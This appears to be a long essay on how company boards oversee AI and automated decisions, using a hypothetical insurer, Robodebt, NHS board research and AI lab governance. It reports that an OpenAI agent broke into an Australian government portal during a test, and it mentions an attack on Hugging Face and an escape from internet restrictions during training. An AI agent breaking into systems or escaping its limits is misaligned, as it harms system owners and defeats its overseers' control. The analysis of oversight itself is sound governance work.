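A total can also fall because a regulator changes what counts. The OCC and FDIC, two American bank regulators, have narrowed formal findings to practices that have caused or could reasonably cause material financial harm, and to certain breaches of law. The rule took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can describe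 lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which managers don't have to show the board. The OCC was already reviewing its outstanding findings against a narrower test in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026).

The regulators want banks to concentrate on the most dangerous risks, and SVB's long and varied list of findings gives some support to that aim. But if formal findings drop from 20 to 12 in 2027, a bank director will need to ask how many the bank fixed and how many the regulator withdrew.

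### Robodebt and the legal advice that stayed in draft

An issue is tracked only once somebody puts it on the list. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years despite legal doubts officials raised before it started. Robodebt was a government scheme built on simple rules, not a company's AI system, but it also made decisions about large numbers of people with little human checking.

The scheme compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. If someone didn't explain a difference, it often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and used that average to calculate a debt. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and properly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to owe money.

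The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced what happened to the legal doubts. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal still indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017, a tribunal member repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a more authoritative ruling, but the government did not appeal. In 2018, an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft.

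The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after advice from its Solicitor-General. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

A company could reduce this danger by opening an issue whenever a lawyer questions in writing, even in a draft, whether an automated decision is lawful, and closing it only on final advice from someone independent of the project. This wouldn't help if senior people preferred not to ask for the advice, but it would leave a dated record that directors and auditors could find.

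### How long does bad news take to arrive?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Documents released in the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

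| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

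(Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States when the breach happened.)

OpenAI found the breach while looking back over billions of test and training runs, so the first 54 days of delay came from failing to detect it. It then waited at least 29 days before telling the agency, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but the portal remained vulnerable in the meantime and only its owner could fix it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within four days of seeing the email. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later.

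OpenAI's published framework puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense because a public report could help attackers find a flaw before anyone repairs it, but that is no reason to delay a private warning to the owner.

OpenAI further delayed the warning by sending it to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then rated the incident "low" impact, apparently because there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive. The low rating may have been fair for the data involved, but it didn't reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government system, which was believed to be a first. A company that escalates issues by rating alone could fail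 to report a similar incident to its board.

The insurer's record of the second-language issue could also hide a delay, because it dates the issue from 15 January, when the chief risk officer rated it. If handlers had first found 11 wrong declines among 40 files in mid-October and then spent three months drawing the larger sample, the company would have known of a possible problem for those three months before the issue's age began to count. Measured from that first evidence, the issue would have been eleven and a half months old on 30 September. The list should show both the date of the first evidence and the date of the rating.

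## What belongs in the report, and what should be left out?

The hypothetical insurer can now give its directors error rates, catch rates, four kinds of exception, a timeline for each pause and the ages of its open issues. Its software could add hundreds of other measurements, nearly all of them accurate, so the company needs a criterion other than accuracy to decide which ones the board should see.

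### Three questions for each figure

A figure belongs in a report if somebody can say in advance which decision it could change, at what value, and who would act. EC-Council similarly advises boards that "a metric that cannot change behavior is noise". The answers have to come before the figure because afterwards people can connect almost any number to some decision.

A typical dashboard at the insurer might contain the first five of these items:

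| Figure | Decision it could change | Value that matters | Who acts | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Whether to cap spending on AI | A bill 20% over budget | The technology manager | Management |
| Number of models in use | None, though a list of them shows which lack approval | One unapproved system | The chief risk officer | The risk committee, as a list |
| Drift score | Whether to recheck a sample of decisions early | The engineers' warning level | The data-science team | Management, and the committee if the recheck finds more errors than usual |
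| Staff training completed | Who may review claims | One untrained reviewer | The head of claims | Management |
| Uptime | Whether to switch to manual work | An outage of more than a day | The head of claims | Management, and the committee after a long outage |
| Valid claims refused | Whether to restrict or replace the system | The limit the board has set | The board | The full board |

A drift score measures how far the system's inputs or outputs have moved from those of an earlier period, which doesn't show whether its decisions are correct. Gartner's *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy* tells boards to track a "drift index", but the score may jump after a storm because more customers are claiming for water damage, even if the system handles every claim correctly. During the burst-pipe fault, the system kept declining about 220 claims a day, so a score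 based on the number of declines would not have moved. Engineers can use the score to decide when to recheck files, but directors need to know what the recheck found.

Uptime doesn't measure decision quality either. At 99.9% uptime, the system was off for about two hours in the quarter, which delayed roughly 100 claims. It also counted as up throughout the twelve days of the burst-pipe fault. The head of claims can see from training records who is allowed to review files, but only the catch rate shows whether those people find mistakes.

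The three questions would exclude a few figures that belong in the report. Directors can't interpret 1,000 wrong refusals without knowing the total number of claims, even though no decision depends directly on whether the insurer received 100,000 or 90,000. The law may also require a board to see certain items whether or not they would affect a decision.

NHS England's *The insightful provider board* (2024), a guide for the boards of health service organisations in England, also sorts information by how often directors need it. They should see some information routinely and some only when there is demonstrably a problem, while some changes so slowly that seeing it every three or six months is enough. The insurer's risk committee could therefore see the full list of AI systems twice a year, but hear about an unapproved system as soon as somebody finds it.

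NHS England expects committees to examine most measures first and then report the issues and risks to the board, not just that they discussed them. If the insurer's risk committee studied error rates for every type of claim, it might tell the board only that refusals of water damage claims are wrong twice as often as other refusals.

### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose customers appeal against 500 refusals a month, and the insurer decides an average of 20% of the appeals in the customer's favour. Even if nothing changes, the figure might by chance be 18% in May and 22% in June, which a report could truthfully describe as a rise of more than a fifth.

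A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits, which mark the range that chance alone would normally produce. For a percentage, the limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the average share and n is the number of cases each month. With p = 0.20 and n = 500, the limits are about 14.6% and 25.4%. If the true rate stays at 20%, the monthly figure will fall outside them only about three times in a thousand. (The formula for the audit sample used 1.96 instead of 3. That suits a single estimate, but on a chart that somebody reads every month it would raise a false alarm about one month in 20.)

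If the insurer instead turns the figure amber whenever it passes 22%, it will turn amber by chance about one month in eight. In a report with 20 such figures, two or three would be amber every month for no reason. Managers would have to explain each one, and they could probably find some event in the past month to attribute it to.

Wide limits can also miss real changes. If the true rate rose to 23%, any one month would have only about a one-in-nine chance of crossing the upper limit. But about 94% of months would be above the old average, so people who use control charts often add a rule that a run of months above the average, for example eight in a row, also counts as a real change. Eight months is a long time for customers to wait, so the insurer would still need its weekly audit to find faults sooner.

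The formula sets limits that are too narrow when counts are very large. The system handles about 33,000 claims a month and recommends declining 20% of them, which gives limits of 19.3% and 20.7%. One wet fortnight could push the share outside that range without anything being wrong. The insurer can instead set the limits at 2.66 times the average month-to-month change, above and below the average share. If that change is one percentage point, the limits become 17.3% and 22.7%.

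As with the exception rate, a change in the mix of cases can push the figure outside its limits. If the insurer upholds 38% of flood appeals and 18% of the rest, a storm that raises the share of appeals about floods from a tenth to half would lift the overall rate from 20% to 28%. Separate charts for the two types would show that neither rate had changed.

A figure inside its limits can still be unacceptable, because the limits are based on how the process has behaved. If the insurer had to uphold half of all appeals every month, the figure would stay within its limits. The board has to decide separately what rate it will tolerate.

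### Control charts in English hospitals

NHS England has spent years trying to get control charts into board papers. Its *Making Data Count* programme offers free tools and training to replace red, amber and green ratings. NHS England (2019) warns against comparing only two points in time, such as this month and last month.

Hospital boards seldom saw such charts before the programme began. In *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017) found 1,488 charts about quality and safety in the board papers of 30 randomly chosen NHS organisations. Only 88 (6%) indicated how much variation chance could explain, and 13 of the 30 boards had no charts that did so.

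The training seemed to increase hospitals' use of control charts at first. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten hospitals that had taken the training with ten similar ones that had not. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals' board papers, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. But the trained hospitals had chosen to take part, so they may already have been keener on the charts.

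A later randomised trial did not confirm the result. In *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) assigned hospitals to immediate training or a waiting list, and 15 took part to the end. The share of control charts rose by 30 percentage points in the trained group and by 29 in the waiting-list group. After adjustment for starting levels, the trained hospitals were 9 points ahead, but the confidence interval ran from 34 points behind to 52 ahead. The waiting-list hospitals had apparently picked up the method elsewhere, since some used summary icons that the programme had designed.

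Having the charts also doesn't mean using them. In the trial, only about a quarter of the 131 text boxes accompanying the charts gave a reason for the variation or suggested a response, and just one explained where the limits came from. The source of the limits matters because a manager who recalculates them after a bad year can make that year look normal.

Neither evaluation examined whether directors made better decisions. Schmidtke and colleagues cite two other randomised trials in which control charts reduced hospital infections and harm from surgery, but an outside organisation produced those charts. The insurer has good reason to use control charts, because the arithmetic is sound and the software is cheap, but it has no evidence yet that adding them to the board pack will change what its directors do.

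### Traffic lights and merged scores

Many dashboards colour each figure red, amber or green according to whether it meets a target. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, found that all five hospitals with a summary table of indicators used these colours on their board dashboards. Many interviewees worried about red or orange flags set off by unrealistic targets. One described directors reacting with alarm to a change that was not statistically significant.

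A misleading green rating can be more dangerous than a false red, because nobody asks about it. Suppose the insurer shows green when fewer than 12% of decline recommendations are wrong. The overall rate is 10%, so directors see green, even though the rate for customers who claimed in a second language is 27.5%. NHS England warns that aggregate figures are not designed to reveal trouble in one part of an organisation, and that the danger is greater in larger organisations.

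Merging different measures into one score hides even more. The insurer could average four percentages:

| Measure | Normal quarter | Burst-pipe fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Staff training completed | 98% | 98% |
| Payment recommendations that are right | 98% | 98% |
| Decline recommendations that are right | 90% | 75% |
| Merged score | 96.5% | 92.7% |

If green starts at 90%, the score stays green during the fault, and it would stay green even if 35% of decline recommendations were wrong. Such scores are common in healthcare, and *The problem with composite indicators* describes six recurring problems with their use there.

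Some directors understandably still want colours and scores. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* notes that people who face too many factors take mental shortcuts that may not serve them well, and that a single score can help them judge overall performance. It also warns that the score may hide serious failings. NHS England still uses colours in *Assessing provider capability*, which asks boards to rate their own organisations on a four-step scale from green to red.

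A colour is most useful when it requires someone to act. At one of the seven companies ASIC studied, amber meant a risk had reached the point for discussion, and red meant the company had to bring it back within the board's limit. ASIC thought this worked well. The icons in Making Data Count are orange when performance is getting worse or consistently misses its target, blue when it is improving or consistently meets the target, and grey when there is no significant change or the results are mixed.

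The insurer can therefore keep its colour ratings if it changes how it sets them. Red should start at a limit the board has agreed, and a summary should take the colour of its worst part instead of the average. Directors of a large company will then have to get used to nearly always seeing something in red.

### A two-page report for the insurer

The specimen below covers the quarter ended 30 September. It assumes the insurer has not introduced referrals to specialists, to keep the totals simple. The limits are examples, and a real board would set its own.

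| Page 1: decision needed today | |
|---|---|
| Problem | When the system recommends declining a second-language claim, it is wrong 27.5% of the time, compared with 8% for other customers |
| Harm | About 550 wrong recommendations a quarter; about 275 customers still get a refusal if reviewers catch half |
| Age | First evidence in mid-October last year; rated high-risk on 15 January; due 31 March, now 31 December after three extensions |
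| Option A | Three specialists decide these 2,000 claims until the repair is ready. They would probably get about 100 wrong |
| Option B | Switch off the recommendations for this group and let the ten reviewers decide alone. Nobody has measured how many they would get wrong |
| Option C | Accept the risk until 31 December, with about 275 more wrong refusals |
| Management recommends | Option A |
| Owner | The head of claims, by name |

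| Page 2: the quarter in figures | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open high-risk issues | 12 open, none closed this year. Nine are past their original due date (over the limit). The oldest is on page 1 | Three past the original date |
| Exceptions | 60 of 1,200 large payments (5%) lacked a second signature (over the limit). Managers recorded 600 waivers, and the audit suggests that about 1,200 more payments (550 to 2,600) broke a rule without one | 2% without a signature |
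| Decisions and exposure | 100,000 claims. The system paid 80,000 alone and recommended declining 20,000, which people reviewed | 85% paid automatically |
| Valid claims refused after review | About 1,050 (700 to 1,600) | 1,500 |
| Invalid claims paid | About 1,650 (800 to 3,200) | 2,500 |
| Human review | Reviewers caught 47.5% of wrong recommendations (33% to 63%). About 5% of their overrides (3% to 9%) made the decision worse | Catch rate of 40% over four quarters |
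| Appeals upheld | July 19%, August 23%, September 21% | 14.6% to 25.4% |
| Pauses | None, and no refused requests. After last quarter's burst-pipe fault, 40 of 400 new declines were wrong, which is the usual rate | Any pause or refused request |
| Not known | How many errors the second reviewer of second-language refusals catches; error rates for other groups of customers; why the signatures were missing | |

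The worst item comes first on both pages, so a director who reads for only two minutes will still learn about the second-language claims. The board would have spent part of the meeting on August's appeals if the report had used a fixed amber threshold of 22%.

The figure of 1,050 comes from the audit sample of 400 declines, in which reviewers had missed 21 wrong refusals (5.25%). Wrong refusals are listed above wrong payments, although there are fewer of them, because the board counts each as five times as harmful. With that weighting, they account for about three quarters of the harm.

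Management gives a recommendation on page 1 and also has to set out the alternatives and their expected errors. Otherwise directors could only approve or reject a single proposal, and could not tell whether a better one was available.

### What existing templates recommend

Several published templates contain similar items. EC-Council suggests a small, stable set of figures that includes exceptions, near misses, accepted risks and the time taken to decide on serious issues. Gartner lists error rates, human override rates and the time taken to detect and repair faults. NHS England's sample report combines control charts with written explanations, and NHS England criticises many reports for describing the data without including causes or the action being taken.

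Gartner and EC-Council disagree about how much a board should see. Gartner attaches about 30 measures to its eight questions, including cost per token and adoption rates. EC-Council would leave model performance to management and considers most usage figures vanity metrics. It also argues that boards should care more about who owns an AI system and how quickly problems reach them than about how well the system performs. That goes too far, because the insurer's second-language issue has a named owner and has reached the board, yet the company is still refusing valid claims.

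Most templates of this kind come from organisations that sell advice or training, and neither Gartner nor EC-Council cites a test of whether boards that used its template made better decisions. The nearest evidence is a 2009 survey of 490 American hospitals by Jiang and colleagues, described in *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*. Hospitals whose boards used a dashboard with national benchmarks scored better on standard measures of care and had lower risk-adjusted mortality. This may be because well-run hospitals are more likely to have good dashboards, and the comparison doesn't show which dashboard items mattered.

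### Does a short report give management more power?

Managers can hide wrong refusals in a long board pack, as ASIC's study of 293-page packs suggested, but they can also leave them out of a two-page report. One of the seven companies ASIC studied had set no group-level appetite for compliance risk, so its board received whatever management considered relevant. ASIC concluded more generally that boards did not control the information they received.

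Duckett argues for reporting more to boards in *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?*. In a 2012 survey of hospital boards in the Australian state of Victoria, nearly all respondents thought care at their own health service was at least as good as at a typical one. Duckett took this as a sign that managers were not giving boards adequate information, and proposed about 70 additional indicators for their reports.

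Those boards mainly lacked a comparison with other hospitals, which a few benchmarks could have provided. The insurer's specimen also lacks a comparison, so directors can't learn from it whether other insurers refuse more or fewer valid claims, and adding seventy more figures about the insurer itself wouldn't change that.

Duckett's worry supports controlling who chooses the figures more than it supports adding pages. The insurer's board could approve the list of figures once a year, with a definition and limit for each. Managers could add figures but would need the board's consent to drop or redefine one. Directors could also read the committee's fuller papers at any time and, at each meeting, pick one figure to trace back to the files behind it. NHS England distinguishes between accepting a figure because an executive vouches for it and accepting it after seeing independent evidence. A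 two-page report written by management can't provide that evidence on its own.

A fixed list also goes out of date. If the insurer starts using AI to investigate fraud next year, the specimen won't show how many honest customers the AI accuses. The board should revise the list whenever the company gives AI a new kind of decision to make, before the system handles its first real case.

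## What lets directors change a decision?

Directors could read the insurer's two-page report, agree that the error rate for second-language claims is worrying, and move on to the next item while the wrong refusals continue. For the report to make a difference, directors have to want to find problems. The board also needs rules that require a decision when a figure is bad, and somebody has to check that managers carry out that decision.

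### Comfort-seeking and problem-sensing

Research on English hospitals gives a good account of how organisations avoid bad news. After serious failures of care went undetected at Mid Staffordshire hospital, *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues, 2013) combined seven smaller studies from 2010 to 2012. These included over 300 interviews, more than 650 hours of observing staff at work, a survey of 621 clinical teams and a review of 793 sets of minutes from 71 boards.

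They distinguished comfort-seeking from problem-sensing. Comfort-seeking managers look for reassurance that all is well. They rely on a narrow range of figures, concentrate on showing outside bodies that they comply, and may dismiss critical staff as "whining". Problem-sensing managers actively look for weaknesses. They use the required figures too, but also make unannounced visits, shadow staff, and send in "mystery shoppers" who test a service by using it.

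A comfort-seeking board would be pleased that the insurer's AI system is right about 96.4% of claims, while a problem-sensing board would ask what happened to the other 3,600 customers. *Organisational culture*, a later guide for NHS boards by Dixon-Woods and Martin, cites an inquiry into maternity care in East Kent, where the hospital trust "wrongly took comfort" from the fact that most births ended without harm. At Mid Staffordshire, the trust neglected over 900 reports that staff had filed about understaffing and other dangers.

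The 71 boards in the study rarely changed how their organisations worked. Their minutes over 18 months recorded 144 new processes or procedures, about two per board. Of these, 73 aimed to raise productivity and 14 concerned safety. The number recorded fell from 62 in the first six months to 26 in the last six.

The researchers did not test whether problem-sensing boards get better results. They developed the two categories by discussing their findings as a team, and the paper contains little of the underlying data. They found lower death rates in hospitals where staff felt supported, but good management may explain both. The distinction is still useful for a board that wants to examine its own habits. Dixon-Woods and Martin warn that visits and listening exercises can't replace analysing and fixing the problems they uncover.

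### Decisions that only the board can take

A reserved decision is one that managers may not take without the board's approval. For AI, the insurer's board could reserve four:

- Launch: giving AI a new kind of decision, such as which customers to investigate for fraud.
- Expansion: letting the system pay more than 85% of claims automatically.
- Restart: switching a system back on after a pause while a high-risk repair is unfinished.
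- Long risk acceptance: living with a high-risk issue for more than 90 days.

Managers can decide everything else. After the burst-pipe fault, for example, the head of claims and the chief risk officer could restart the system without board approval because the repair was complete and had passed a test on new files. Reserving many decisions for the board would slow the company down and fill the board's agenda with changes that engineers could reverse in an afternoon.

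The wording matters because managers can divide a large change into small ones. If the board had to approve only increases of more than two percentage points at a time, managers could raise automatic payments from 80% to 90% in five steps without its approval. The insurer's 85% limit prevents this because it applies to the total share paid automatically.

The board should also settle what happens if it doesn't decide. Suppose it accepts the second-language risk until 31 December but next meets on 20 January. If the system keeps running, about 60 more customers will get a wrong refusal before that meeting. Switching off the recommendations for these customers when the acceptance expires would give managers a strong reason to bring the question back before then.

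When a decision reaches the board, the paper has to offer options that the company could carry out. Managers can make their preferred option look inevitable by placing it between one that is far too expensive and one that is reckless. The options should always include stopping the system, with an estimate of the effect on customers, because few directors will order a stop without knowing whether it would leave 20 customers waiting or 20,000. The head of claims, whose budget depends on the system, has little reason to argue well for stopping it, so the chief risk officer could write that part instead.

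### An amber level and a red level

Boards also need triggers, which are values or events agreed in advance that oblige someone to act or inform the board. Like one of the companies in ASIC's study, the insurer could have an amber level that requires discussion and a red level that requires action. It should set both before it sees the results, since managers who have just breached a limit can usually find reasons why it was too strict.

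The insurer's limit is 1,500 valid claims refused after review in a quarter. Suppose the board makes that the red level and adds an amber level at 1,200. Each wrong refusal in the audit sample of 400 declines represents 50 customers. The figure turns amber at the 25th wrong refusal and red at the 31st. Because of sampling, it will sometimes change colour by chance and sometimes fail to change when it should:

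| True number of valid claims refused | Chance of at least amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 (the usual number) | 21% | 2% |
| 1,700 | 96% | 73% |

Amber would therefore give a false alarm in about one of every five quarters, which is acceptable if each one takes the committee only half an hour to discuss. Red would give a false alarm about once in twelve years, so the board can attach a more demanding response to it. With a red level alone, the board would miss a rise to 1,700 in about one of every four quarters.

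The rule also has to specify which number is compared with the limit. If the handlers found 34 wrong refusals, the best estimate would be 1,700 customers, but the 95% interval would run from about 1,150 to 2,250, so a manager could point out that the true number might be under the limit of 1,500. If the company acted only when the whole interval was above the limit, it would have to find 43 wrong refusals, or about 2,150 customers. The insurer should use the best estimate, because hundreds of people would lose their claims if it waited for near certainty.

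### One breach, from the alarm to a verified change

If four of the ten reviewers in the specimen report had left at the end of June and nobody had replaced them, the other six would have had seven minutes for each file in the reported quarter instead of 12. Their catch rate would have fallen from 47.5% to 15%, so 1,700 of the system's 2,000 wrong recommendations would have become refusals.

| Date | What happens | Who is responsible |
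|---|---|---|
| 22 September | The 31st wrong refusal turns up in the audit sample | The audit handlers, who tell the chief risk officer |
| 22 September | The insurer stops sending refusals but keeps paying claims | The head of claims |
| 24 September | The chair of the risk committee hears of the breach | The chief risk officer |
| 29 September | The committee holds a special meeting and chooses a remedy | The committee |
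| 31 October | Four new reviewers are due to have started | The head of claims, by name |
| 20 November | A test shows whether reviewers are catching mistakes again | Internal audit |
| 3 December | The committee reads the result at its regular meeting | The committee |

The trigger works before the quarter ends because the handlers count wrong refusals as they find them. The immediate response, which the board agreed when it set the red level, also does fairly little harm. It delays about 1,500 refusals for a week. Most of the customers affected have invalid claims and lose only time, while those with valid claims face a delay instead of a wrong refusal.

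By 29 September, the chief risk officer has found that reviewers are spending seven minutes on each file. The committee's paper lists three options. The insurer can borrow eight claims handlers from other work until it has hired four reviewers, which should bring wrong refusals back to about 1,050 a quarter. It can stop using the system's decline recommendations and have people decide those claims, though six reviewers couldn't keep up. Or it can carry on as it is and wrongly refuse about 650 more customers a quarter than it would with ten reviewers.

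The committee chooses the first option. Four of the borrowed handlers fill the empty places, and the other four spend about two and a half weeks rereading the refusals that are waiting. Minutes as sparse as those ASIC read may leave out the directors' questions, but a useful minute here would take only a few lines:

*A director asked why nobody had replaced the four reviewers. The head of claims said that the hiring freeze the board approved in May had prevented it. The committee exempted reviewers from the freeze and rejected the option of carrying on. The head of claims will have four new reviewers in post by 31 October. Internal audit will test the result by 20 November.*

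The question showed that the board had helped cause the breach. It also gave the committee something to change besides staffing, which mattered because another hiring freeze could do the same damage.

At the December meeting, directors have to check both that managers carried out the order and that it worked. Payroll records can confirm the first. To test whether the order worked, internal audit plants 200 valid claims with wrong recommendations among the reviewers' files. The reviewers catch 94, or 47%, compared with 30 of 200 in the summer, an improvement too large to be chance. The ordinary audit sample would be less convincing, because if it found 21 wrong refusals in the next quarter instead of 34, the fall could be luck.

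About 1,550 customers who were wrongly refused before 22 September still need to be paid. If the insurer can pick out the 5,000 refusals most likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example, rereading them would take about 1,000 hours and find about 1,100 of the mistakes. The committee should give this work its own owner and deadline, because otherwise the company may fix its process and never pay the people it harmed.

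### Sources that managers don't control

In this example, directors learned of the breach from people who don't report to the head of claims. The insurer could arrange its independent sources like this:

| Source | Who appoints or chooses | Who pays | What directors can learn | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The audit committee approves the hiring and dismissal of its head | The insurer, from a budget the committee approves | Whether repairs and board orders worked | Staff may lack the skills to examine AI |
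| Chief risk officer | The chief executive, but only with the risk committee's consent | The insurer; the committee sets the bonus | Breaches between meetings | Works every day with the managers being judged |
| Outside evaluator | The risk committee | The insurer | How its system compares with others | Wants to be hired again |
| Staff reports | Staff come forward themselves; reports go to the committee's chair | The insurer pays for the reporting line | Faults that no figure shows yet | Staff may fear for their jobs |
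| Affected customers | Internal audit picks them at random | The insurer pays for the interviews | What a refusal did to them, and why they didn't appeal | Each knows only one case |

The insurer pays for all of these, so their independence depends mostly on who can dismiss them or cut their budgets. At U.S. Bank, managers could cancel the tests that showed they were wrong. If the head of claims' budget funds the insurer's audit of 400 declines, the audit may be cut in the first round of savings. The board can prevent this by requiring the risk committee's consent before anyone reduces the sample.

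Directors can hold private sessions with the chief risk officer or the head of internal audit, without other managers present. These sessions need no budget. The committee should hold one at every meeting, because if it holds them only when someone asks, the request will look like an accusation. Directors can ask what the officer or audit head would have put in the report if nobody had edited it.

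Directors can also look for themselves. A director who spent a morning beside a reviewer would see how much of each file the screen shows. An internal auditor could pose as a claimant and submit a test claim in a second language. These checks would not show how common an error is, but they could suggest what the next audit sample should measure.

Staff usually know about faults first, and they are also the easiest source to silence. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its board's safety committee and two other oversight bodies. They said in the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information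 and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* in the Financial Express.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Even a justified dismissal can silence other people if they don't know what the rule was. A board can reduce that risk by writing down what staff may tell directors and approved outside evaluators. It could also require a director to review any proposed dismissal of someone who has recently raised a safety concern.

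### The White House Accord and its board committees

Several AI developers have now promised to give their boards independent reports. On 29 September 2026, US president Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

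- The company monitors its models and controls what they can do, including whether they can break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and has problems fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure that the company repairs what they find.

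The fourth layer resembles what the insurer's board needs, because its committee hears from people outside the chain of management and remains responsible until the repair is complete. But the Accord is voluntary. It sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor, so each company can choose its own evaluator and tests, and two committees could receive equally reassuring reports after very different examinations. The companies have said they will meet regularly to agree on standards. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

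On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

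Other terms are narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey but will instead look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, finds plausible. But he objects that they fall well short of a separate pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a serious gap for a board committee, which needs this information. If managers negotiate what an evaluator may examine, directors will get independent answers only to the questions managers agreed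 to. The committee could avoid this by setting the scope itself and receiving the full report before anyone cuts anything from it.

In November, Nvidia announced a new board committee to oversee national security policy and export rules. The committee has three directors, will meet at least once a quarter and will work with independent experts, according to Free Press Journal's *NVIDIA Tightens Board-Level Oversight Of National Security & Export Controls*. Two of the company's compliance teams will report directly to it as well as to the interim chief executive. This is a good design for getting information to directors, but the committee doesn't oversee the safety of AI models, and the announcement doesn't present it as a response to the Accord.

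### Who controls the laboratories' boards?

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, including Astra, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a secondhand report from a Chinese technology outlet. If that is right, the board has kept a strong power for itself. But a veto over releases alone would not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face or September's escape from internet restrictions, because both happened during OpenAI's own testing or training. To prevent such incidents, a committee would also need a say over which tests and training runs may start, and a trigger that stops them.

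The same outlet reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether the committee had asked for changes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee that month, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Publishing the committee's decisions, even months later, would help them do so.

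Anthropic's arrangement relies more on who chooses the directors. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that there should eventually be five. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

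The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself, but it can elect and remove most of the directors, who could dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Once the company sells shares to the public, its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

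A vacancy can also weaken a majority that looks secure on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), reports that in early October the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats but had filled only three. Other shareholders had elected the other three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president. If the board had split evenly, the chief executive would have had the deciding vote. The post also notes that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check how anyone might dissolve it.

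### Can directors do this well?

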